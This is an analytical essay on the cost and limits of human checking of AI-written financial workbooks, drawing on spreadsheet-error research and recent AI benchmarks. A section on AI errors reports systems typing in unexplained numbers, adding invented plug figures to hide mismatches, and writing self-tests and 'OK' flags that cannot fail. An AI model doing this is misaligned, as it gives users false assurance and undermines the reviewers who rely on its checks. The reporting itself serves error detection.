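The audited drafts must also be the same kind that people will later use unchecked. Finding no errors in summaries of company filings is not evidence about cash-flow workbooks, and a new version of the AI system may have a different error rate. A bank that receives thousands of similar workbooks a year could complete 352 audits in a few months, but the factory owner, who has one new forecast a month, would need 29 years.

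### Where the formula breaks down

The numbers above depend on the assumption that the chance of finding an error stays the same from minute to minute. In practice, a reviewer may see the obvious errors at once and then get stuck, or may need time to understand a workbook before finding any. When Lijo tried detection curves of both kinds, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors changed as AI systems improved. In 11 of 12 comparisons, reviewers who trusted the AI system too much were still faster and let through more errors, and the remaining comparison showed no difference. Lijo proves that excessive trust can never lead to more checking or fewer escaped errors, whatever the detection curve.

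Some errors may also be impossible to find by reading the draft. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) allows for this in its detection formula. If the AI system assumes that the factory's customers pay within 30 days when they take 60, the owner's accountant could trace every formula and find nothing wrong. If a fifth of all errors were like this, Lijo's calculation would show errors remaining after checking in about 2.8% of drafts when the error rate is 10%, and in about 1.8% when it is 5%. A better AI system would then leave fewer errors in the finished work, as well as reduce the time spent checking.

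Lijo also assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that repairs never introduce new ones. Neither assumption is safe for a large workbook. Lijo has tested the theory's predictions only on AI reviewers. The values of *k*, *R* and *c* in the example are illustrative, but researchers could estimate *k* by planting errors in workbooks and recording how long reviewers take to find them. If reviewers find 60% of the errors in ten minutes and only 62% in twenty, the exponential curve is wrong and longer reviews are a poor way to catch the rest.

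Huang and colleagues estimate that the clinician in their example caught about 9% of the AI system's errors. But the clinician got 15 of the 38 cases right with AI, and the AI system alone got 14, so the estimate is based on a difference of one case.

### When someone else pays for the errors

So far the reviewer has weighed her own time against the whole loss from an escaped error, but an employee often bears only part of that loss. Suppose an error wastes 600 minutes in total, and the employee who missed it loses only 60 of them. Her threshold is then 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, she gains nothing by checking, but her employer would want her to spend 12 minutes on each draft.

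Huang and colleagues analyse this conflict more generally. In their theory, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI and not check. Near certain thresholds, a small difference in checking skill changes which option a worker chooses. Some workers then produce worse results for their employer than they did without AI, even though they act sensibly and know exactly how reliable the AI is. More accurate AI can make this worse if workers respond by no longer checking.

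### Rework can hold up other tasks

An error that checking misses can also delay unrelated work if the people who fix it have other tasks waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo study a team that handles tasks one at a time as they arrive at random. In their main example, a task takes an hour on average by hand, with little variation. With AI, the team spends half an hour reviewing each draft, but 15% of drafts come back with an error that takes about two hours and twenty minutes to fix. The average with AI is therefore 51 minutes per task, which saves nine minutes.

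The average wait before the team starts on a task is

*λ × E[T²] ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × E[T]))*

where λ is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, *E[T]* is the average number of hours a task takes, and *E[T²]* is the average of the square of those hours. Because of the square, a few very long tasks can lengthen the wait a lot. With one new task every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI gives longer waits until about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. Beyond that point the team could barely keep up by hand, and the time AI saves on each task matters more than the occasional long repair.

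These waits leave out the time spent on the task itself, which is shorter with AI. When we add it, a task takes about 93 minutes from arrival to completion with or without AI. By the same formula, tasks take longer overall with AI only when about 0.48 to 0.67 arrive per hour, and then by little more than a minute.

Rarer but larger repairs would cause longer delays. If 5% of drafts came back for repair and each took seven hours to fix, the average time spent per task would still be 51 minutes. But with one new task every two hours, a task would take about 131 minutes on average from arrival to completion, compared with 93 by hand.

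Checking also causes more delay when the queue is long, because every other task has to wait while the reviewer works. Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold for checking has the same form as Lijo's, except that each minute of review counts more heavily against checking when the team is busy. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the extra work lengthens the queue. The error risk above which a draft is worth checking then rises from about 11% to 33%. Something similar could happen in a finance team at the end of a quarter, when more workbooks come in and some of them are unusual.

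Bartolucci and Vivo chose these figures for illustration and leave measurement to future work. They suggest recording all the time people spend on a task, including rework after handover.

### Larger tasks

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort will remain proportional to the size of the task even as AI systems take on larger jobs. Liang treats a task as a long series of decisions. A person has to specify what she wants for the decisions that are new to the AI system, and she also has to inspect a share of the output. A better AI system reduces the effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes her twice as long.

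Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the assumptions. In the simulations, a more capable AI system cuts human effort per decision by more than half, but effort still grows in proportion to the task because the simulation adds a fixed amount of checking effort for every decision.

Lijo's formula gives the same result under similar assumptions. If a workbook twice the size is twice as likely to contain an error, and an error takes twice as long to find, the best checking time also doubles, from 12 minutes to 25 in the example. The share of workbooks that still contain an error after checking doubles too, to 1.7%.

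But a well-built workbook doesn't have to take longer to check as it grows. If the formula for total payments is the same in every month, an accountant can check it once and then confirm that the other columns contain exact copies, whether there are 12 of them or 120. Liang accepts that automated tests and proofs can keep checking time from growing with the size of the output.

### Is checking the scarce resource?

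Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of automating tasks to fall quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the results to fall more slowly, because it depends on experienced people's time. They conclude that the amount of AI output people can afford to verify will limit how much the economy gains from AI.

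In their formula, verifying a task costs more when the checker's wage is higher or when it takes longer to learn whether the work was right, and less when the checker is more experienced. A programmer finds out within milliseconds whether code compiles, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. The factory owner's accountant can find a missing tax row in the forecast in an afternoon, but nobody will know whether the sales figures were right until the year is over.

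Two of their assumptions make verification look scarcer than it may turn out to be: that only verified AI output is productive, and that the rest is a source of waste and risk. In Lijo's example, however, an unchecked draft with a 0.5% chance of error loses only three minutes on average, so it could still be very useful. These assumptions are more reasonable when errors are extremely harmful. If a missed error lost 60,000 minutes, checking would save time on average at any error rate above about 0.008%.

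They also count a check as verification only while it needs human judgement. Once a computer can do it, it becomes part of carrying out the task. Verification therefore stays scarce partly by definition. An accountant whose software automatically compares every column of a workbook still has less to check, even if the software's comparison doesn't count as verification.

Catalini and colleagues also worry that companies will have fewer skilled checkers in future, because people learn to spot errors by doing the junior work that AI is replacing. They cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study didn't measure whether anyone has become worse at checking. Lijo's formula suggests that if less experienced reviewers took an average of ten minutes to find an error instead of five, they should spend 18 minutes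 instead of 12 on each draft with a 10% chance of error. Even then, twice as many errors would escape.

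## How often are human-built spreadsheets wrong, and do reviewers notice?

The examples so far use assumed values for two numbers in Lijo's formula: how often a draft contains an error and how long a reviewer takes to find it. Researchers have studied both in spreadsheets built by people since the 1980s. Their findings provide a baseline for AI-written models, because without a workbook from Claude, the factory owner or her accountant would have to build one and could make mistakes too.

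### Errors in the laboratory

Much of the evidence comes from Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets from written descriptions. On average, 3.9% of cells contained an error. Some studies calculate this share, called the cell error rate, from formula cells only, and others from all the cells people filled in.

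The researchers know the right answer to each task, so they can find every mistake. For example, *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes a task in which business students projected two years of income for a company that makes slow cookers. The researchers counted a mistake only in the cell where the student made it, not in later cells that inherited the wrong number.

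Most people in these studies were students, and professionals might do better. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that, on one simple task, undergraduates made errors in 2.2% of cells, MBA students with little spreadsheet experience in 2.1%, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience in 1.1%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so experience could still halve the error rate. Professional programmers make mistakes at a similar rate. In four large collections of code inspections, reviewers found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines.

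### How small error rates add up

An error rate of 1% sounds harmless, but the figure at the bottom of a spreadsheet usually depends on many formulas. If each of *n* formulas has a chance *e* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

*1 − (1 − e)^n*

| Error rate per formula | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 1,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
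| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Errors in real workbooks are not independent, mainly because people copy formulas. Suppose the factory owner's forecast has 20 rows of formulas across twelve months, or 240 cells. If she writes each formula separately and gets 1% of them wrong, there is a 91% chance of at least one error. If she writes 20 formulas and copies them across correctly, the chance is only 18%, although any mistake will then affect all twelve months. Errors also cluster in badly built workbooks, so more workbooks are free of errors than there would be if errors were independent.

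### What auditors count as an error

Spreadsheets in daily use are larger than laboratory ones, and their owners have had time to correct them, but auditors don't know how many errors there are to find. In Panko's compilation of audits, 94% of 85 such spreadsheets had errors. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, also report an average cell error rate of 5.2%, and researchers came to accept a rate of about 5%.

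The audits behind these averages counted very different things:

| Workbooks | Number | With errors | Cell error rate | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited by Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 91% | not reported | A result off by at least 5% |
| Audited by KPMG | 22 | 91% | not reported | "Major" errors that could matter to a decision |
| A telephone company's capital budget | 1 | 100% | 1.2% | Errors that a team of three found by inspecting the formulas |
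| Two workbooks rebuilt in another modelling language | 2 | 100% | 2.2% and 2.5% | Errors that came to light in the rebuilding |
| Workbooks submitted to the UK tax authority | 7 | 86% | 0.4% | Errors that meant more tax was due |
| An international firm's accounts | 3 | 100% | 3.0% | Irregularities that the builder agreed were errors |
| Project-finance models | 30 | 100% | 6.9% | Issues that auditors raised about early versions |

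The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In an older audit, the UK tax authority found errors in just 11% of 273 small-business submissions, but it counted only errors that meant more tax was due.

Powell, Baker and Lawson argue in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008) that these audits can't support a reliable estimate. Three of the seven sources are unpublished, and most give little detail on what counted as an error or how the auditors looked for errors. The 5.2% average comes from 43 workbooks, 30 of which are the project-finance models. The 6.9% for those models is the share of distinct formulas that auditors queried in a first version, and the builders then revised each model six times on average. Without those models, the average falls to 1.3%, based on only 13 workbooks.

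Even the 1.3% average includes many harmless errors. In the international firm's accounts, only 241 of the 1,832 error cells involved a wrong number. Counting only those cells would lower the average to about 0.7%.

### Fifty working spreadsheets

Powell, Baker and Lawson at Dartmouth College then did a larger audit with a published method, reported in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2009). They examined 50 workbooks containing 270,722 formulas in total. The workbooks came from consulting firms, a bank, a college, an energy company, a state agency, business-school contacts and websites. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training.

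The auditors began with two auditing programs. One maps which cells in each sheet hold text, numbers or formulas, and which formulas are copies, so a total that breaks the pattern of its row stands out. The programs also flag suspicious cells, such as formulas that refer to blank cells. The auditors followed up these leads, read all the remaining formulas and changed some inputs to see whether the outputs responded sensibly. They could not ask the builders questions, and they accepted a suspicious formula unless they were confident it was wrong.

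They found errors in 1.79% of formula cells. Many of these were numbers typed directly into formulas. If the factory owner types a tax rate of 20% into each month's formula, the forecast is right until the rate changes. Errors that gave wrong results affected 0.87% of formula cells, and 43 of the 50 workbooks had at least one. About half of these errors were references to the wrong cell, and about a third were faulty logic.

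The average hides large differences. By the stricter definition, two thirds of the workbooks had error rates below 2%, but the worst had 17%.

The Dartmouth and laboratory rates may be closer than they look, because working spreadsheets contain many copied formulas. In Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, the median workbook had 1,294 formulas, but only 105 to 193 distinct ones, depending on which program counted them. Workbooks with errors had a median of seven separate mistakes, and 58% of all mistakes gave wrong results. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that people got roughly 2% to 4% of distinct formulas wrong.

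The audits took 3.25 hours on average and ranged from 0.8 to 15.3 hours. Aurigemma and Panko think this was too fast to find all the errors. They report that commercial inspections take from 25 to several hundred hours, and that software reviewers miss far more errors when they read more than 100 to 200 lines an hour. But in the median workbook, the auditors had to check no more than about 60 distinct formulas an hour. Aurigemma and Panko's more serious objection is that the auditors didn't know what the builders had meant to calculate, so they could easily have missed wrong assumptions, such as one about the factory customers' payment terms. The true error rate is therefore probably higher than 0.87%, as Powell and colleagues themselves say.

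### The 110-million-dollar cell

An error rate doesn't measure how much the errors matter. In Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, two researchers independently audited each of 25 workbooks from five organisations and combined their findings. This time they discussed every suspicious cell with the workbook's builder. Only 117 of the 381 issues they raised were errors. If the same share of the issues raised in the project-finance models were errors, the 6.9% rate would fall to about 2%.

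Correcting 47 of the 117 errors changed nothing, often because the wrong cell held the same number as the right one. For the other 70, the researchers recorded how much the correction changed the most important cell that depended on the error, or the erroneous cell itself if no other cell depended on it. Most of the changes were below 10%, but four were above 100%. The largest change in dollars was $110,543,305, in a workbook from a large company.

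That sum is the change in one cell's value, and the study doesn't establish that anyone lost money. Some builders said that a wrong result was close enough or that they no longer used it. Builders thought errors had made only a few of the workbooks useless. They may have been right, but they were judging their own work.

The researchers had the impression that important spreadsheets were no better than unimportant ones. A workbook for scheduling doctors and nurses was nearly perfect, although a mistake would have done little harm. Workbooks for calculating tax liabilities in the billions were hard to understand and full of errors.

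Two careful auditors found no errors in any of the five workbooks from one small consulting firm, which shows that people can build working spreadsheets that pass a careful audit. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) suggests that the firm must have had a serious engineering process, such as having several people test every cell, but that is a guess.

### What reviewers miss

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers usually plant errors in a spreadsheet and ask people to find them. Panko counts nine such experiments with over 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the errors on average, even though they knew that looking for errors was their whole task.

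Some errors are much harder to find than others. Aurigemma and Panko reproduce results from an experiment in which 65 people, with almost seven years of spreadsheet experience on average, inspected a workbook containing 15 planted errors:

| Planted error | Share of people who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| Total covers an incomplete range of cells | 52% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
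| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Faulty table lookup | 6% |

The missing tax row in the factory owner's forecast is an incomplete-range error, so about half of these reviewers might have noticed it. A number stored as text looks normal on screen, but Excel leaves it out of a total.

Planted errors may differ from the ones people make naturally, so Aurigemma and Panko gave students 44 of the slow-cooker spreadsheets, which contained 97 genuine mistakes. The students found 56% of them, close to the usual result. They caught 69% of slips in carrying out a correct plan, such as typing the wrong cell reference, but only 48% of mistakes in the plan. Planning mistakes made up 84% of the total. Two programs that flag suspicious cells produced only 5 helpful flags out of 970 opportunities. The Dartmouth auditors found software much more helpful, but they relied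 heavily on its maps, which this experiment didn't test.

Professionals did somewhat better than students in one experiment. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students to correct a workbook with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 72% and the students 58%. An earlier experiment had found that experienced spreadsheet users were faster but no better at finding errors. Bishop and McDaid suggest that participants in that experiment may have misjudged their own expertise.

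The professionals also left errors uncorrected in formulas they had looked at. One formula tested spending against a limit of 7,000, although a note on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Nearly all the professionals looked at the formula twice, but only 38% corrected it. Another formula took its value from the wrong cell on a different sheet. For this one, 38% corrected it, and a further 46% noticed the error but replaced the formula with another wrong one.

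### Reading more slowly

Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells each person selected. People who inspected more of the workbook corrected more errors, and coverage accounted for 64% of the variation between people. Time probably matters too, but most of the evidence comes from software. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites two sets of software inspections. In one, reviewers found errors in 1.6% of lines at 50 lines an hour and in 0.6% at 200. In the other, the share fell from 3.7% at 150 lines an hour to 0.8% at 750. Some reviewers may have read faster because the code was cleaner, so speed might not explain the whole difference.

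These results suggest that finding an error takes longer than the five minutes in Lijo's example. Bishop and McDaid's professionals took about 28 minutes to correct 72% of the errors. If the chance of finding an error stays the same from minute to minute, that implies an average of about 22 minutes to find any given error. If a draft has a 10% chance of containing an error, using 22 minutes instead of five raises the best checking time from 12 minutes to 22, and the share of drafts that still contain an error afterwards from 0.85% to 3.7%. The true figures are probably lower, because the 28 minutes include time spent fixing errors.

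### Two reviewers and 1,000 formulas

Extra reviewers help, but less than one might expect. In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students looked for eight planted errors alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% and groups found 83%. If each student had a 63% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, groups of three should have found 95%. Bishop and McDaid pooled the individual results of every possible group of three students, with no discussion between them, and got 81%, when the same calculation predicts 93%.

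The students found fewer errors together because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose a large workbook has 1,000 distinct formulas, of which ten (1%) are wrong, and each reviewer finds 60% of the errors on average. The table shows how many errors remain under three assumptions, if repairs never introduce new ones.

| Assumption | After one review | After two | After three | Chance that an error remains after two |
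|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors are equally hard to find, and reviewers are independent | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Each reviewer finds 90% of five easy errors and 30% of five hard ones | 4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 92% |
| All reviewers notice exactly the same errors | 4 | 4 | 4 | 98% |

Under the middle assumption, three reviewers together find 83% of the errors. That is very close to the results of both experiments, so this assumption is the most realistic of the three. Under it, the second reviewer finds only 1.5 of the four errors the first one missed, because nearly all of those are hard to find. Reducing the expected number of errors to 0.1 would take about five reviewers if all errors were equally hard to find, but eleven under the middle assumption.

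Reviews like these are also slow. At 100 formulas an hour, two reviewers would need ten hours each and would probably still leave two or three errors. It may be better to give the second reviewer a different job, such as rebuilding the main result from the original data, which might reveal errors that are hard to see by reading formulas.

### How little testing people do

Few spreadsheets get even one such review. The Spreadsheet Engineering Research Project's *Results of On-line Survey of Spreadsheet Usage* (2006) covers 1,597 people, most of whom described themselves as experienced users. In the survey, 17% said they never tested spreadsheets and 24% said they always did. Among those who said what share of time they spent on testing, 83% said 10% or less. The most common testing method was "common sense", used by 67%, while 46% examined formulas individually. Two thirds said their organisations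 had no standards for spreadsheets.

Panko recommends spending 25% to 40% of development time on testing, as software companies do. A faulty spreadsheet usually displays a plausible number instead of crashing as some faulty programs do, so people who don't test their spreadsheets have little chance to learn how often they are wrong. In one experiment Panko describes, the median participant put the chance of having made an error at 10%, but 86% had made one. When the researchers told a class of participants that only 14% of them had got everything right, well over half raised their hands to say they were probably in that group.

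The survey is 20 years old, and habits may have changed. But builders this confident in their own formulas have little reason to spend a third of their time testing them.

### A fair comparison for AI

An AI-written model should be compared with the workbook a person would otherwise have built for the same job, after whatever checks each would normally get. The published error rates are only a rough guide. The 3.9% rate describes people's first attempts in a laboratory, so it is the closer match for an AI's first draft. The 0.87% rate describes workbooks that people had already used and perhaps corrected, and it leaves out errors the auditors missed. Comparing an AI's first draft with that rate would make the AI look worse than it is.

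Researchers who run such a comparison should count separate mistakes as well as faulty cells. Otherwise, an AI system could lower its cell error rate without correcting anything, by copying correct formulas to extend a forecast from 12 months to 120. The same people should inspect every workbook for the same amount of time and, as in the audits Lijo recommends, should not know who or what built it.

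They should also measure how many errors are left after review. Suppose a person's workbook has ten errors and a reviewer finds 60% of them, so four remain. If an AI-written workbook has six errors but the reviewer finds 30% of them, slightly more than four remain. The detection rates in this section all come from errors that people made or planted, so they may not hold for errors made by AI systems.

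Matching human accuracy is also a low standard for important decisions, since 43 of the 50 working spreadsheets in the Dartmouth audit contained at least one wrong result. If the factory owner's accountant would otherwise have given her an untested forecast, an AI-written workbook with the same error rate is no worse, but she should still check it before deciding how much to borrow.

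## What goes wrong in models written by AI?

The best AI systems now get most simple financial workbooks right but about half of the hardest ones wrong. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 combinations of AI system and software on 101 tasks written by finance experts. Each task is a workbook that contains only instructions, assumptions, questions and sometimes supporting data. The AI system has to build the model and use it to answer the questions. In one task, it must forecast a company's accounts for every day of ten years, value the company and answer 130 questions. The experts estimated that this would take a modeller with a few years' experience about nine hours.

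A workbook counts as accurate only if every answer is right. The top systems solved most of the easy tasks. The best score was 59% on tasks of medium difficulty or above, and 45% on the hardest tasks.

Poeltl and colleagues also graded each workbook on more than 100 other criteria, such as whether its formulas contain typed-in numbers and whether it states its units. To pass, a workbook needed the right answers and no more than a few faults. The top performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed on 16% of tasks. An AI judge did most of the grading and missed 11% of the faults that experts found in a sample, so the researchers treat the pass rates as upper bounds. But the researchers give no human score for comparison, and many workbooks built by people would probably fail too.

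Two tests from earlier in the year used older AI systems. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks that take investment bankers five hours on average. The best system, GPT-5.4, produced work that needed no more than light edits on about 16% of the tasks, and bankers rated none of its files ready to send. The match with GPT-6 Astra's 16% is a coincidence, since the tasks and pass marks differ.

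In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), AI systems had to complete partly finished workbooks. On the financial modelling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 got 90% of the required cells right on average, but only 34% of the workbooks were entirely correct. When it had to find and repair errors in existing workbooks, only 12% were entirely correct. We can't compare the 10% of wrong cells with the error rates for human-built spreadsheets, because the benchmark counts every cell that a faulty formula makes wrong, which can be hundreds, while the laboratory studies of people count the mistake once.

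Scores from different tests can't show how fast AI systems are improving, but Ian Schnoor of the Financial Modeling Institute thinks they improved abruptly. In *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), published by the British accountants' body ICAEW, he says AI tools were "lousy" until February 2026, when they first became able to build strong models.

### From typed-in numbers to tests that can't fail

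Some AI systems type in numbers instead of formulas. In *MBABench*, the first version of the test, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) describe a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, where Claude worked out the results outside Excel and pasted them in. The numbers were right, but nobody could trace them, and they would not change if an assumption changed. If the factory owner's forecast were built this way, she could halve her expected sales and still see the same closing balances. Lau and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 typed in most of the key values in its financial models, although the files looked promising at first.

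An AI system can also invent a figure, which accountants call a plug, to make totals agree. A company's assets should equal its liabilities plus the owners' stake. Suppose the assets come to $500,000 and the other side to $488,000 because the workbook leaves out a loan. Adding $12,000 of "other liabilities" makes the balance sheet balance, but the loan is still missing and the reader can no longer see a mismatch. ICAEW tells reviewers to look for plugs in AI-written models but doesn't say how common they are.

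Mistakes about time periods can be very small. In Poeltl and colleagues' test, one system modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46. Others were instructed to model staff pay every two weeks but entered a full month's salary each time. In an example from Yen and colleagues, Claude added up the wrong range of quarters but still got the expected answer because the quarterly figures were so close together. Checking the result would not reveal that error today, but the same formula could give a wrong answer next year. Mistakes about units can be much larger. If the factory owner's workbook lists wages in thousands of dollars and sales in dollars, a formula that subtracts wages from sales without converting them will deduct only a thousandth of her wage bill.

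A formula can also be sound but calculate the wrong quantity. In the ten-year daily forecast, seven systems reported the company's share capital (933.6 million) instead of the change in share capital that appears in its cash flow (26.4 million). In a merger model from Lau and colleagues, an AI system added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting it from expenses. That can overstate the company's sales while leaving the profit figure right.

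Other errors come from unstated assumptions. Some systems had a company repay its debts only from cash, even though it could also draw on a credit line. This assumption doesn't appear in any cell of the workbook, so a reader has to notice that the option to use the credit line is missing.

Finally, AI systems often write tests that their own work is bound to pass. GPT-6 Astra set one forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether it was between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always is. In another workbook, Grok 4.6 added a summary cell that shows "OK" unless a test shows "FAIL". A broken test shows an Excel error instead, so the summary still shows "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found flags with the same flaw in dozens of workbooks.

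### What reading the formulas can find

Poeltl and colleagues looked for the cause of the error in every workbook with a wrong answer. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of what a reviewer would need in order to find each kind of error.

| Cause | Share of wrong workbooks | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Simple interest instead of the compound interest requested | The instructions |
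| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it | Knowledge of finance |
| Failed delivery | 15% | Blank answers, or formulas that show an error message | The recalculated workbook |
| Mistakes in building | 11% | A tax payment recorded as money coming in | The formulas |
| No sense check | 2% | More than 100% of customers using a product | The results |

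By this count, a checker who traced every formula but never read the instructions could miss the causes of nearly three quarters of the wrong workbooks. She would still notice some of these errors, since a salary bill twice the normal size looks odd to anyone who knows the company. She would also find most typed-in numbers, and tests that can't fail, which the table counts only if they led to a wrong answer.

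Formula checks are less useful with the strongest systems. Among the Claude and GPT systems, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the wrong workbooks, and mistakes in building or delivery caused 13%. For the weaker systems, the figures were 52% and 47%. Stronger systems make far fewer mistakes in building, but Poeltl and colleagues found no reduction in misreading or poor judgement. A reviewer with limited time should therefore compare the workbook with the request before tracing the formulas.

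Some workbooks are also hard to trace. Claude Fable 5.1 answered one of the hardest tasks correctly, but it used nested formulas spread over roughly 150,000 cells. A reviewer might need days to confirm the answer.

### How AI errors differ from human ones

People misunderstand tasks too. In the slow-cooker experiment, most mistakes were in planning, and reviewers found these harder to catch than slips. The strongest AI systems seem to show an extreme form of the same pattern, with few slips and many misunderstandings.

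They may also make fewer errors per formula than people do. Suppose a task needs 100 distinct formulas, and a mistake in any of them makes at least one answer wrong. If 59% of workbooks have every answer right, the error rate is about 0.5% per formula. If 45% do, it is about 0.8%. In the laboratory, people's first attempts had errors in 3.9% of cells. The comparison is very rough, because the true number of formulas varies from task to task and the questions test only some of the results. An AI system can also test its workbook before handing it in, so its "first attempt" may include several rounds of correction.

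*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (2026), which examines well-known spreadsheet disasters, argues that AI may reduce typing slips but repeat a wrong formula everywhere it appears. Such errors would be harder to find with software that highlights breaks in a pattern, because the pattern would be unbroken. ICAEW, however, calls AI "notorious" for changing formulas partway across a forecast, which such software would find easily. Both can be true, since an AI system may copy one formula across all the months or write each month's formula separately.

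Studies of computer code have produced similar results. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found that AI-written code had fewer bugs overall and took less effort to fix, although on competition-level problems it sometimes had structural faults that the human code lacked. The study counted bugs with a program that scans code for known kinds of fault, so it could easily miss code that solves the wrong problem. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI-written code shared common mistakes with human code, and another study that identified ten bug patterns that differ from human ones.

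### Does a finished look hide errors?

When people build a workbook in a hurry, a reviewer can notice missing labels and half-finished sheets and know to look more closely. AI systems produce tidy layouts whether or not the numbers are right. Poeltl and colleagues report that on harder tasks the workbooks stay complete and well structured, but the models inside them are more often wrong. AI-written workbooks also have visible faults, such as columns too narrow to show their numbers, but these depend more on the software than on the accuracy of the answers. The same AI system could pass far more tasks in one product than in another, with a much smaller difference in accuracy.

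In American Banker's *Pressure, FOMO*, Moshe Sambol of the software company Lightrun says developers trust AI-written code because it looks good, and that silent errors can take weeks or months to emerge. He also says teams regularly spend more time fixing AI-generated bugs than AI saved them. Lightrun sells debugging software, so it benefits if banks believe this. Its survey found that engineers in finance spend 39% of their working hours debugging AI-written code, but as with Sage's survey, we can't tell how much of this work AI has added.

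There is better evidence that people leave AI errors uncorrected. *TableTalk* (2025) reports a study in which people built spreadsheets with two AI tools. Evaluators found formula errors in the finished work from both, and the researchers concluded that participants had relied too much on the AI-written formulas. Some participants struggled to debug formulas because they didn't understand them. But we can't work out from the remaining errors what share people caught along the way, and the AI systems of the time made more mistakes than current ones.

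Trust probably affects how carefully people check AI output. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of 319 knowledge workers, found that people's confidence in the AI system and in their own ability at the task predicted whether they thought critically about its output. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their thinking, so it can't establish how many errors they missed. In *Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (2026) have designed an experiment that would be more informative, because its software logs whether people check AI-written material containing fabricated citations under different amounts of time pressure.

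None of this evidence separates the effect of a finished look from the effect of the errors themselves. The graders who found GPT-4 users' wrong recommendations more persuasive weren't looking for mistakes. To test the claim on workbooks, researchers could plant the same errors in a tidy workbook and an untidy one, tell half the reviewers that an AI system built it, and compare how many errors each group finds in an hour. Reviewers typically find 60% of the errors in human-built spreadsheets. Until someone runs this test, that figure is a reasonable guess for slips in AI-written spreadsheets, but it is probably too high for misread instructions, particularly if the reviewer hasn't seen the request.

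### Not knowing when to stop

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association), Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech, who studies how people work with automated systems, explains why checking is tiring. The writer of a report usually knows when it is good enough, but a checker doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so it is much less obvious when to stop. An AI system gives few clues, because it delivers good and bad work "in the same confident voice".

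A reviewer can use Lijo's formula to calculate when to stop checking only if she knows how often drafts contain errors and how long those errors take to find. Feigh's reviewer doesn't know either unless she has kept records from many similar drafts.

Feigh also describes a problem with motivation. Hours of checking may reveal only that nothing was wrong, which feels unproductive, and people who work with reliable automation can become less vigilant. Airport screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones. Looking for a threat in an X-ray image is quite different from tracing formulas, so the effect could be much weaker in workbooks. But if it does occur there, errors will become harder to find as AI systems improve. Suppose that in Lijo's example the share of drafts with an error falls from 10% to 1%, but finding an error takes ten minutes on average instead of five. Checking would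 no longer be worth the time, and 1% of finished drafts would contain an error, slightly more than the 0.85% before. People would still be better off, because the expected time lost per draft would fall from 18 minutes to 6.

Finding an error also creates more work, since someone has to correct it and check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people who had found a mistake were less likely to fix it when the fix took more effort. A reviewer who finds that a forecast uses the wrong payment terms may be tempted to leave a note instead of rebuilding the forecast.

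### Do errors erase the gains?

Some press coverage goes much further than Feigh does. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) covers Feigh's article under a headline saying that errors are erasing any productivity gains, and concludes that AI is "much more trouble than it's worth". Feigh writes that the time and mental energy spent on checking often counter the gains. She also cites real improvements in office work and says the studies do not establish a universal "tax" from verification.

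The stronger claim is false as a general statement. In the published trials that Lijo compares, programmers with an AI assistant finished a self-contained task in 56% less time, with no significant change in how often they succeeded. Less-skilled customer-support workers resolved 30% more cases per hour, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled workers in the same study got little or no faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

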